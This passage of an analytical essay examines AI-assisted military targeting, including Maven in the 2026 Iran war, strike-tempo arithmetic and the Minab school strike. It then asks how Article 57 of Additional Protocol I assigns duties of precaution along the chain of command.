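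A shortage of targets also restrains an armed force only if it insists on a separate file for each target. Bomber Command had no shortage when it aimed at city districts. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham, who argues that AI gave Israel the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a campaign based on data and specific targets. If he is right, the old limit came partly from the need to give a reason for every strike, and software made reasons easier to produce.

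### How fast were the strikes in Iran?

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. US Central Command claimed more than 5,000 after ten days, according to Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. CSIS found that the pace then settled at 300 to 500 a day. By the war's 32nd day the administration claimed 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The last two totals imply an average of about 270 a day after the tenth day, slightly below the CSIS range.

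Airwars compared the opening of the war with other recent campaigns. Where Airwars gives only a total, the daily average below is that total divided by the number of days.

| Campaign | Targets declared | Period | Average per day |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 | first six months | about 17 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | 23 days, by Airwars' count | 478 |
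| Israel in Lebanon, 2024 | 12,500 | about two months | about 200 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 | 52 days | just under 20 |
| Israel in Iran, 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 | about 4,000 | first 100 hours | about 1,000 |

Armed forces supply these numbers themselves and have no common standard for counting a target, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Yemen and Iran is too large to dismiss. Central Command was already using Maven in 2024, yet US forces hit fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen the following year. The software may have made a faster campaign possible, but the faster pace was chosen by leaders who wanted a much larger war against a much larger country.

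The first day in Iran is also weak evidence that software had ended the shortage of targets. According to CSIS, US forces were working from a list Central Command had kept for years, so their need for new targets was lowest on the day they struck the most. CSIS thinks the rate of adding targets probably fell once that list ran out, because staff need time to identify and validate a new target and prepare an attack. Aircraft maintenance, tired crews and the cost of long-range missiles (about $3.5 million each) also slowed the campaign. In Lebanon, Israel declared 1,600 targets on the first day and 280 on a day later that week, although it already had the Gospel.

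It is unclear how much Maven contributed. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Those may have been new targets or precise aim points for places already on the list. Foreign Policy in Focus credits Maven with supporting almost all of 13,500 US strikes, but "supporting" a strike could mean anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the war, according to Newsmax.

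Palantir has been more open about productivity. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person had done equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, the labor per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar did not say what the work included.

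His claim is also less reassuring than he seems to have intended. A person who works 12 hours a day for two weeks has 168 hours, or about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. That might be enough time to assign an aircraft and a weapon to a target that others had already checked, but not to find out what a building is used for.

### Minutes per target

The time available for checking follows from a simple formula:

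minutes per check = (reviewers × minutes in a shift) ÷ (targets × checks per target)

Suppose 40 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, without breaks, on 1,000 targets due for attack the next day. They have 28,800 minutes between them, which gives each target 28.8 minutes. If every target needs four separate checks, such as its location, its present use, the civilians nearby and the legal grounds for attack, each check gets 7.2 minutes. (The staffing is invented.)

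| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Minutes per check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 96 | 24 |
| 500 | 57.6 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 7.2 |

To spend an hour on each check at 1,000 targets a day, the armed force would need 334 reviewers. Whoever sets that pace without hiring them has decided that most checks will be short, however conscientious the reviewers are. Reviewers can still divide their time unevenly, giving two minutes to a radar in the desert and an hour to an office beside a clinic. But to do that they must already know the clinic is there, and a quick check may miss it.

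This arithmetic doesn't apply to work done on targets before a war. Analysts may have spent weeks on a file years earlier, and attacking 1,000 places in one day doesn't reduce the time they spent. But a building can change hands or purpose after an analyst describes it, so a careful armed force would check again shortly before launch, and the formula applies to that check. Before the Iran war, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's inquiry into that strike. With three days instead of one, the 40 reviewers would have 21.6 minutes for each check.

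### Early Maven use in Somalia

Software that lets an armed force attack more places may lead to more civilian deaths even if no single strike becomes more dangerous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept from November 2026, offers one of the few chances to examine both the number of strikes and the danger of each. It compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

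| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths matches the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. On that calculation, the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

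The rise in harm per strike, from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about 9) to one in five of the later ones (about 31), is also uncertain. With so few cases, the difference of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it could easily be chance.

The larger problem is that other things changed besides Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without new software. Some strikes in the "before" period probably took place under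 the looser rules too, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not know. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

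The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that trackers using broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States.

Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, still holds despite these objections. The data don't establish that Maven increased harm, but they fit the view that political leaders can change the death toll by changing the rules and the pace, with or without AI.

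Choosing Somalia for early use also put particular people at risk. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and she writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. They were presumably lower only for the United States, since a Somali driver whom the software misidentified as a fighter would have lost as much as an Iraqi one.

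### Can faster analysis leave more time for care?

Maven's backers hoped it would protect civilians, and there is a reasonable argument that it could. If analysts once spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Drew Cukor estimated, a 7.2-minute check would include about 13 seconds of analysis. If software gathered all the data, the reviewer could spend the full 7.2 minutes thinking about the target.

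Software could also catch mistakes that people make. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report from the American research organization CNA, drew on thousands of incidents to identify how military operations had harmed civilians. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. A program that compared the pilot's aim point with the reported position of the threat might have raised an alarm. The New Indian Express reports that Palantir has since developed functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it.

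Lawfare similarly argues that the fault lies in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not in the use of AI, which the military could use to reduce civilian harm. Accuracy still matters to the argument, because less accurate software creates more work for reviewers. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old for a system that developers keep changing, and they measure only object recognition, which is one part of judging a target.

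But a commander who gains time doesn't have to use it to review targets more carefully. With 33 times as many minutes for analysis, the commander could let reviewers study the same number of targets for longer, or order about 33 times as many targets and leave reviewers 13 seconds for each. Evidence from the Iran war suggests that the United States did not use the time it saved to protect civilians. Military Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

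### What a planner leaves to others

A planner can decide roughly how many targets an armed force attacks, what kinds of targets they are, and how quickly staff must approve them. Analysts still choose the particular buildings. Reviewers, the authorizing officer and the crew can each stop a strike even if the plan and the civilian casualty allowance permit it.

How far those people can reduce the killing depends on whether the planned pace is a maximum or a quota. Suppose analysts nominate 1,000 targets, 100 of which are mistakes, and reviewers catch half the mistakes and pass every good target. If the pace is only a maximum, the force carries out 950 strikes, 50 of them on mistaken targets.

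If it is a quota, staff must find 50 replacements. The best candidates are already on the list, so suppose half of the new nominations are mistakes. Analysts must nominate about 67 more to get 50 through the same review, and about 17 of those 50 will be mistakes. The reviewers reject more bad targets than before, yet the number of mistaken strikes rises from 50 to 67. They save the people at the addresses they reject, but other addresses are bombed to meet the planner's quota, much as Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the list in 1945.

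## Which decision led to the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there, and children were in class. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American target records apparently still described it as military.

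### What is official and what is reported

The most detailed official findings come from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, the UN Human Rights Council's panel of three experts. In September 2026 it concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Amnesty International (2026) had already reported that the attack hit the school individually, along with 12 other structures in the compound next door, so someone had probably given the school its own aim point.

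The mission interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, video and documents, but could not enter Iran, its chair says in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The mission therefore had better evidence about the building than about what American staff knew.

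The US government has said little on the record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 13 March that Central Command had appointed an investigating officer, Just Security reports. The officer, an Air Force general from outside the command, submitted a report in April. In May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of 21 September, the Pentagon had not released the officer's report and said only that the investigation was continuing.

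Most of what is known about the American decisions comes from unnamed people who took part in the inquiry or knew about it. They had access to evidence that outsiders lack, but some may have had reasons to blame another office or a contractor.

The death toll is also uncertain. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, and Shalev cites an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Military Times gives at least 168. Lawfare and a UN special rapporteur put the number at 175 or more, and one American newspaper reported nearly 200. Estimates of the number of children vary much less, with most close to 120.

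### How the school stayed on the target list

The original target entry, which listed the building as naval property, was probably correct, but it became wrong when the building's use changed and nobody corrected it. The building stood inside the IRGC compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis cited by Military Times. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that the walls and entrances separating the school from the base were complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

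In 2019, an American analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

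The analyst's remark went into a system that was not connected to the database. If staff were supposed to send corrections to the database separately, the analyst failed to do so. If the analyst reasonably believed that such remarks reached it, the fault lies more with the people who ran the two systems. Either way, correcting the database in 2019 would very probably have saved the school. According to military experts interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a target identified as a school would have come off the list.

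Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, and none of them updated the entry. Old satellite images are the usual explanation. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. But that would date the images to about 2019, when the school already had its wall, its separate entrance and its painted playground. If both reports are right, the old pictures may already have shown a school. (The military's images may have been less clear than the commercial one from 2018, or older than reported.)

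Albergotti calls the changes in the satellite images "subtle", while the UN mission says murals, signs and play areas made the school readily identifiable. Both may be right, because a reviewer checking whether a naval building is still standing can miss things that would be obvious to someone asked what the building is for.

Senior officials had reason to know that the records were unreliable. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

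The military had also shown that it could fix a target list like this one. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. They needed more than a year to update the most critical information. If someone had ordered a similar effort for Iran in 2024, it might have saved the school, even if that person had never heard of Minab.

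### The days before the attack

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first day of strikes. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that this left less time to finalize targets. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's naval force was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

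The people who demanded this pace could have known that it would leave less time for checking. But reviewers had examined the building several times in the years before the war, when nobody was rushing them, and had left the entry unchanged. A slower campaign would have given them another chance to correct it, though they might have left it unchanged again. Still, a reviewer may take more care with a target due for attack tomorrow than with one the military may never attack, so the last check could have been the most valuable.

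Albergotti reports that people would normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to check images of the site for changes. This procedure has a weakness, because the software best suited to finding a change is used only after a person suspects one. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a check for Minab.

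A commander can also order formal target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. This step is optional under military doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that omitting it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable." Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it used this process is unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

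Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site either. These teams map the civilians around a target and look for ways to attack it that put them at less risk. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021, and the reviews became routine, though not mandatory. Hegseth then cut the teams by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department and one at Central Command. The officials also blamed a decision not to involve the remaining staff in planning and operations. The omission therefore followed from two deliberate decisions.

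One person working 12 hours a day for an assumed three days would have had about two minutes to check each of 1,000 targets. The original team of ten would have had about 22 minutes for each, long enough to find the school's website, but the officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site. Staff who assumed that the building was naval might have looked for civilians only in the buildings around it.

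### Approval and launch

The Pentagon has not said who approved the strike or what that person saw. That person probably relied on a civilian harm estimate based on the same wrong entry. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected little risk to civilians. If so, a low limit on expected civilian casualties would not have stopped the strike.

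The missiles arrived between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning. If they had arrived at three in the morning, they would probably have destroyed an empty school. By the but-for test, the choice of hour was therefore as necessary for the children's deaths as the database entry was. But planners who thought they were attacking a naval building had no reason to think about school hours, so they were not choosing whether to kill the children.

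The missiles were Tomahawks, which ships and submarines launch from far away, so the launch crew was probably much like the missile crew in the earlier example, which knew only the coordinates and the launch time. The crew could have refused to fire, but it probably had no reason to, and another crew might have carried out the order instead. It may also have had no chance to learn what the first missile had done before the second one hit.

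### What users expected from Maven

Officials involved in the inquiry said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for the data. But they added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

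This misunderstanding can be dangerous even if the software does everything its makers promised. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are out of date. If the software catches 90 percent of outdated entries and staff remove them, only two will remain. If it has no such function, it will raise no warnings and all 20 will remain. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the software checks for old data will treat the lack of a warning as evidence that a target is sound. (The numbers are invented.)

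Palantir may be right about its contract, but the contract doesn't show what its staff knew about how people used Maven. Several former senior military officials work for the company, and some have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. If they knew that officers were relying on a check that didn't exist, they should have warned those officers, but there is no public evidence that they knew. Central Command's leaders had a more obvious duty to prevent the misunderstanding, because they were responsible for how their staff checked targets.

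After the strike, Palantir added functions for re-examining intelligence, and a person familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check could have been available earlier if someone had asked for it. It doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned in February, because nobody has established that the earlier version was supposed to find outdated entries.

### Was the outcome settled in target development?

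A corrected entry would have protected the school regardless of the campaign's pace or who approved the strikes. More time, a larger civilian-harm team or better software would have helped mainly by making someone more likely to notice the error. The narrowing test also points to target development, because the entry explains why a missile hit this building and not an ordinary school elsewhere in Minab.

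But it is hard to find anyone in target development who decided that the children would die. The person who first listed the building was choosing a naval facility, and the analyst in 2019 recorded the change. Later reviewers left the entry as it was, perhaps without considering whether to change it. Their inaction contributed to the strike, but it was a moral choice only if they recognized the question and ignored it, or deliberately avoided asking it.

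The reviewers may still be at fault. Anyone who knew the school could in theory have warned the US military, but only some people had the job of keeping the military's target records accurate. As with McMahan's soldier who is ordered to protect innocent people, a duty to prevent harm can make a failure to act much more serious. How serious it was here depends on what the reviewers saw and what they were supposed to check. A reviewer who saw a playground and did nothing is much more to blame than one who was only asked to confirm the building's coordinates.

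The officials who described the inquiry said that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than from a single catastrophic one. But some of the contributing decisions were large. Setting the pace of the first day, cutting the civilian-harm teams and leaving the database unrepaired all affected the whole target list. The people who made these decisions had no particular reason to think about Minab, but they could have foreseen that a long list based on old records would contain mistakes. They were in a similar position to someone who lowers a classifier threshold, knowing that more people will die by mistake but not who they will be.

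### Human error, overreliance or recklessness

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said in March that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike. Information that has emerged since supports their account of how the school came to be listed as a target, because the wrong entry was years old when staff put it into Maven. The inquiry's officials are instead trying to explain why nobody caught the mistake before the attack. They said staff relied too much on the software, which is also a human error.

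Albergotti also argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a program designed to make those checks, but Central Command was already using AI, and the school still reached the target list. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, says the command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

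The UN mission's judgment is harsher than either of these explanations. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The mission went further and found that the failure to update the records and confirm that the building was military "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires noticing the danger. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had been reckless, and called the attack a war crime. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report, saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

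The mission's finding concerns the United States as a whole, and it is harder to say which person knew of the risk. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed but did not order the strike. Whoever approved it may never have heard of the analyst's remarks. That person could still have been reckless if they approved a long list knowing that many of its records were old and that staff had not checked them properly. But they would have known only of a risk somewhere on the list, with no particular reason to suspect this building.

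One report about the mission's findings would change that assessment. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry attributed the strike to an outdated classification. If there was also new intelligence about a commander, someone had a specific reason to look at this building before the attack and ask who else was inside.

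## Whom do the laws of war treat as deciding on an attack?

If American officers struck the Minab school because they believed a senior commander was inside, somebody had a legal duty to check that belief. The most detailed rules on who must check what are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. The article gives some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who may be several people. It doesn't assign its other duties to anyone in particular, so they can fall on anyone able to carry them out.

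### What Article 57 requires

| Clause | Duty | Whom the text names | Limit on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in military operations | Nobody in particular | None stated |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Verify that the target is military and that the Protocol permits an attack on it | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | "Everything feasible" |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | "All feasible precautions" |
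| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching a disproportionate attack | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | None stated |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that is civilian or specially protected, or one that would be disproportionate | Nobody in particular | Applies once the problem "becomes apparent" |
| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians | Nobody in particular | "Unless circumstances do not permit" |
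| 57(3) | Among targets offering a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians | Nobody in particular | Applies when there is a choice |

Constant care is the vaguest of these duties and also the broadest. It applies to all military operations, which in the Protocol include troop movements and other activity before any fighting, and not only to attacks, which are acts of violence against the enemy. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this wider wording gives the clause legal force of its own, though many readers take it as a mere statement of purpose. He was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) but wrote in a personal capacity. If he is right, the duty of care can begin before anyone plans a particular strike.

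Quéguiner holds that a commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. Before the attack, somebody must obtain more information if there is doubt, and update the information if time has passed since the planning. He criticizes American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which relied partly on tracing satellite phones, because a phone can change hands before the bomb arrives.

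The choice of methods includes the hour and direction of an attack. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed some factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river and not on houses.

Under the proportionality rule, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A civilian casualty allowance covers only the expected harm, which supports Harrison's point that nobody can set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets.

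How much military advantage an attacker can weigh against civilian harm depends on what counts as the attack. Ten states have declared that they assess the advantage from an attack as a whole (Gaudreau, 2003, *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*). This makes sense if an army must destroy every bridge over a river to stop an advance, since destroying one bridge would achieve little. But the advantage must still be military, according to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, so an attacker can't count the pressure to surrender that civilian suffering creates.

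### How far down and how far back

Earlier rules placed duties on fewer people. Under the Brussels Declaration of 1874, a draft code of war, only the officer commanding the attacking force had a duty to warn a defended town. Draft rules from 1956 applied to whoever was responsible for ordering or launching an attack. The 1977 text added those who plan one.

Gaudreau reports that delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol disagreed sharply over this wording. Some violations of Article 57 can be war crimes, and critics thought a criminal rule should be more exact about whom it bound. Switzerland worried that junior officers would be given responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, so it entered a reservation that Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above.

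No other state set a minimum rank, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. According to the ICRC's commentary, a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover all situations, including close combat, where lower-ranking officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians. Outside Article 57, the ICRC defines "commander" broadly enough to include a non-commissioned soldier in charge of a few others.

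The other declarations concern information rather than rank. Britain declared that people "planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks" must rely on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Australia's declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, covers the same three groups. These declarations protect an officer from being judged in hindsight, but "reasonably available" includes more than what the officer actually read. In the Minab case, the question would be whether someone approving the strike could reasonably have found the 2019 analyst's remarks.

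The Protocol doesn't define planning, so it is less clear how far back the duty goes. Switzerland's 2019 proposal, *Elements for a political declaration on the challenges of protecting civilians*, includes the whole targeting process among possible precautions, from defining the desired end state to developing targets and assessing results. But treating target development as a precaution doesn't mean that everyone who works on it has a personal duty under Article 57.

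The duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends furthest down the chain. The ICRC's commentary applies it to those who plan or decide on attacks, but primarily to those who carry them out. On 14 April 1999, NATO planners who had already attacked vehicles in Yugoslavia began to doubt that the convoy was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attacks when it reported civilian vehicles. Quéguiner thinks they acted properly at that point, but could still be liable because they should have had those doubts before the first attack.

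Lawyers disagree about how much the people who carry out an attack should second-guess the plan. In a coordinated operation, a single tank driver can't see the advantage of destroying all the bridges, so some lawyers argue that only those who gave the orders can be criminally responsible for a disproportionate attack. Quéguiner replies that a driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under a targeted bridge can't assume that the planners knew about them, and must at least stop to let them leave or ask for confirmation of the order.

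### The states that have not joined

Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, as DIPublico's *40th Anniversary of the Additional Protocols of 1977* notes. Iran signed it in 1977 but is not known to have ratified it. Article 57 therefore doesn't bind any of the three as treaty law.

They are still bound by customary law, which comes from states' general practice and their belief that the law requires it. In Rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law, the ICRC finds a counterpart to each duty in Article 57. States dispute some of the details. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL 2021) reports that a speaker at a 2021 conference in Sanremo accepted that custom requires certain precautions but noted disagreement about their exact scope and wording. The speaker stressed that these views were personal and not Israel's. The United States has long supported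 the principle of taking all practicable precautions.

The American reservation to NATO's presumption about civilian objects matters only after a commander has tried and failed to resolve a doubt. American and British commanders both have a duty to try, and for a school in an old database, this is the duty that matters most.

### Does faster targeting change what is feasible?

When Britain signed the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as whatever was practicable in all the circumstances, "including those relevant to the success of military operations". The ICRC warned that this could let armed forces put military success ahead of protecting civilians whenever the two conflicted. Britain changed its definition when it ratified the Protocol, to include both humanitarian and military considerations. Several other states did the same.

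Lack of time can make a precaution impracticable. If a missile launcher will be visible for only five minutes, nobody can spend an hour studying it. Quéguiner accepts faster procedures for such targets, provided they still allow real precautions. According to the account he cites, American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 usually worked well for planned targets, but often not for targets that appeared suddenly.

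Software that produces targets quickly creates a different kind of shortage, in the time reviewers have to check them. Suppose a proper check takes 90 minutes. The 40 reviewers in the earlier example have 28,800 minutes between them in a day, enough to check 320 targets. If the software nominates 1,000, they can't properly check the other 680. On Quéguiner's reading of the duty to verify, the commander must not attack those 680 until someone has checked them. The commander can't spread the same minutes across all 1,000 and claim to have done everything feasible, because it was also feasible to wait.

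The need for surprise across a whole campaign is a weak reason for skipping checks on a building that could have been attacked later. Military considerations do count, and an overwhelming first day may prevent the enemy from firing back. But how much a delay matters militarily depends on the target. Waiting to attack a mobile launcher may mean losing the chance to hit it, while a naval building will still be there the next day.

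New software can also make more precautions feasible. Quéguiner argues that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, but must use them if they own them and can practicably do so. Some lawyers object that this holds richer armed forces to a higher standard. He replies that the rules exist to protect civilians, and that feasibility already depends on what each side has. By the same reasoning, a headquarters with a program that can compare old and new images of a site in minutes may have to run it as part of doing everything feasible to verify the target.

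This distinction also applies to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. By analogy with weapons, it may be hard to show that Article 57 or its customary counterpart required the United States to employ a team of a particular size. It is easier to argue that planners should have consulted the remaining staff, since consulting people already employed was presumably practicable.

### Five people in the chain

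The approving commander most clearly counts as deciding upon an attack, because approving a strike is deciding upon it, even if the commander barely looks at the file. Commanders may rely on intelligence from others and aren't expected to have personal knowledge of the target. But Quéguiner holds them responsible if they receive reliable intelligence and still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. If a commander approves a list of 400 targets with one signature, the duty to refrain from "any" disproportionate attack applies to every target on the list.

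A campaign planner who chooses categories of target for a whole war isn't obviously planning "an attack". The case for including planners is stronger when their choices are more specific. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq gave up the idea of landing troops at Kuwait City, partly because fighting in a city would have killed many civilians. Quéguiner treats this as a precaution in the choice of methods. Planners who set the hour of the first wave, or the number of strikes in it, are making a similar choice, so they probably share the duty to minimize harm.

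An analyst who classifies a site may not be planning or deciding on an attack. Preparing a file for tonight's strike is plausibly part of planning it, but keeping a database in peacetime probably isn't. Quéguiner writes that there are as many levels of liability as links in the chain of decisions, and that intelligence services are responsible if their information is unreliable. This is more plausible as a claim about the state than about each analyst, since Article 57 doesn't mention intelligence staff. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 was not planning an attack. The people who put the old entry on the target list for the first day were planning one, and they had the duty to update it.

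The 1977 text does not directly address an officer who sets a classifier threshold, because the officer never considers a particular attack. If analysts independently examine each person the classifier marks, the threshold only determines whom they examine. But if they check only that the person is male, they are relying on the threshold for verification, and there is a strong argument that whoever set it has helped to decide on every attack that follows.

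Article 57 also constrains the choice of threshold indirectly. In the earlier example, 53 percent of the people added by the looser threshold were not fighters. A commander who knew only that a man belonged to that group could not be convinced that the man was a lawful target. At the strict threshold, 14 percent of the names were wrong, and the law sets no percentage at which doubt becomes unacceptable. Britain and France have declared that the presumption of civilian status applies to people only where "substantial doubt" remains, but they have not said how much doubt is substantial.

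The launch crew usually has a duty to act only on what becomes apparent to it. A missile crew given only coordinates may never learn anything that triggers this duty. A pilot who sees children in the yard must break off the attack and report them. Superior orders don't remove this duty. A pilot who finds and selects a target in flight also decides on the attack, and so must verify the target. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, emphasizes the need to determine exactly what the law requires of people who plan, decide on and execute attacks.

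### From a breach to a war crime

Failing to take a feasible precaution breaks the law, but is not automatically a crime. According to Quéguiner, a state is responsible for a negligent act but not for a mistake that happened despite all feasible precautions. A state responsible for negligence may owe compensation even if no court could convict any of its officers.

A criminal conviction requires a mental element, a particular state of mind in the accused. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, an attacker commits a grave breach by wilfully making civilians the object of attack and causing death or serious injury. A disproportionate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive harm. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, similarly covers intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that the harm will be "clearly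 excessive".

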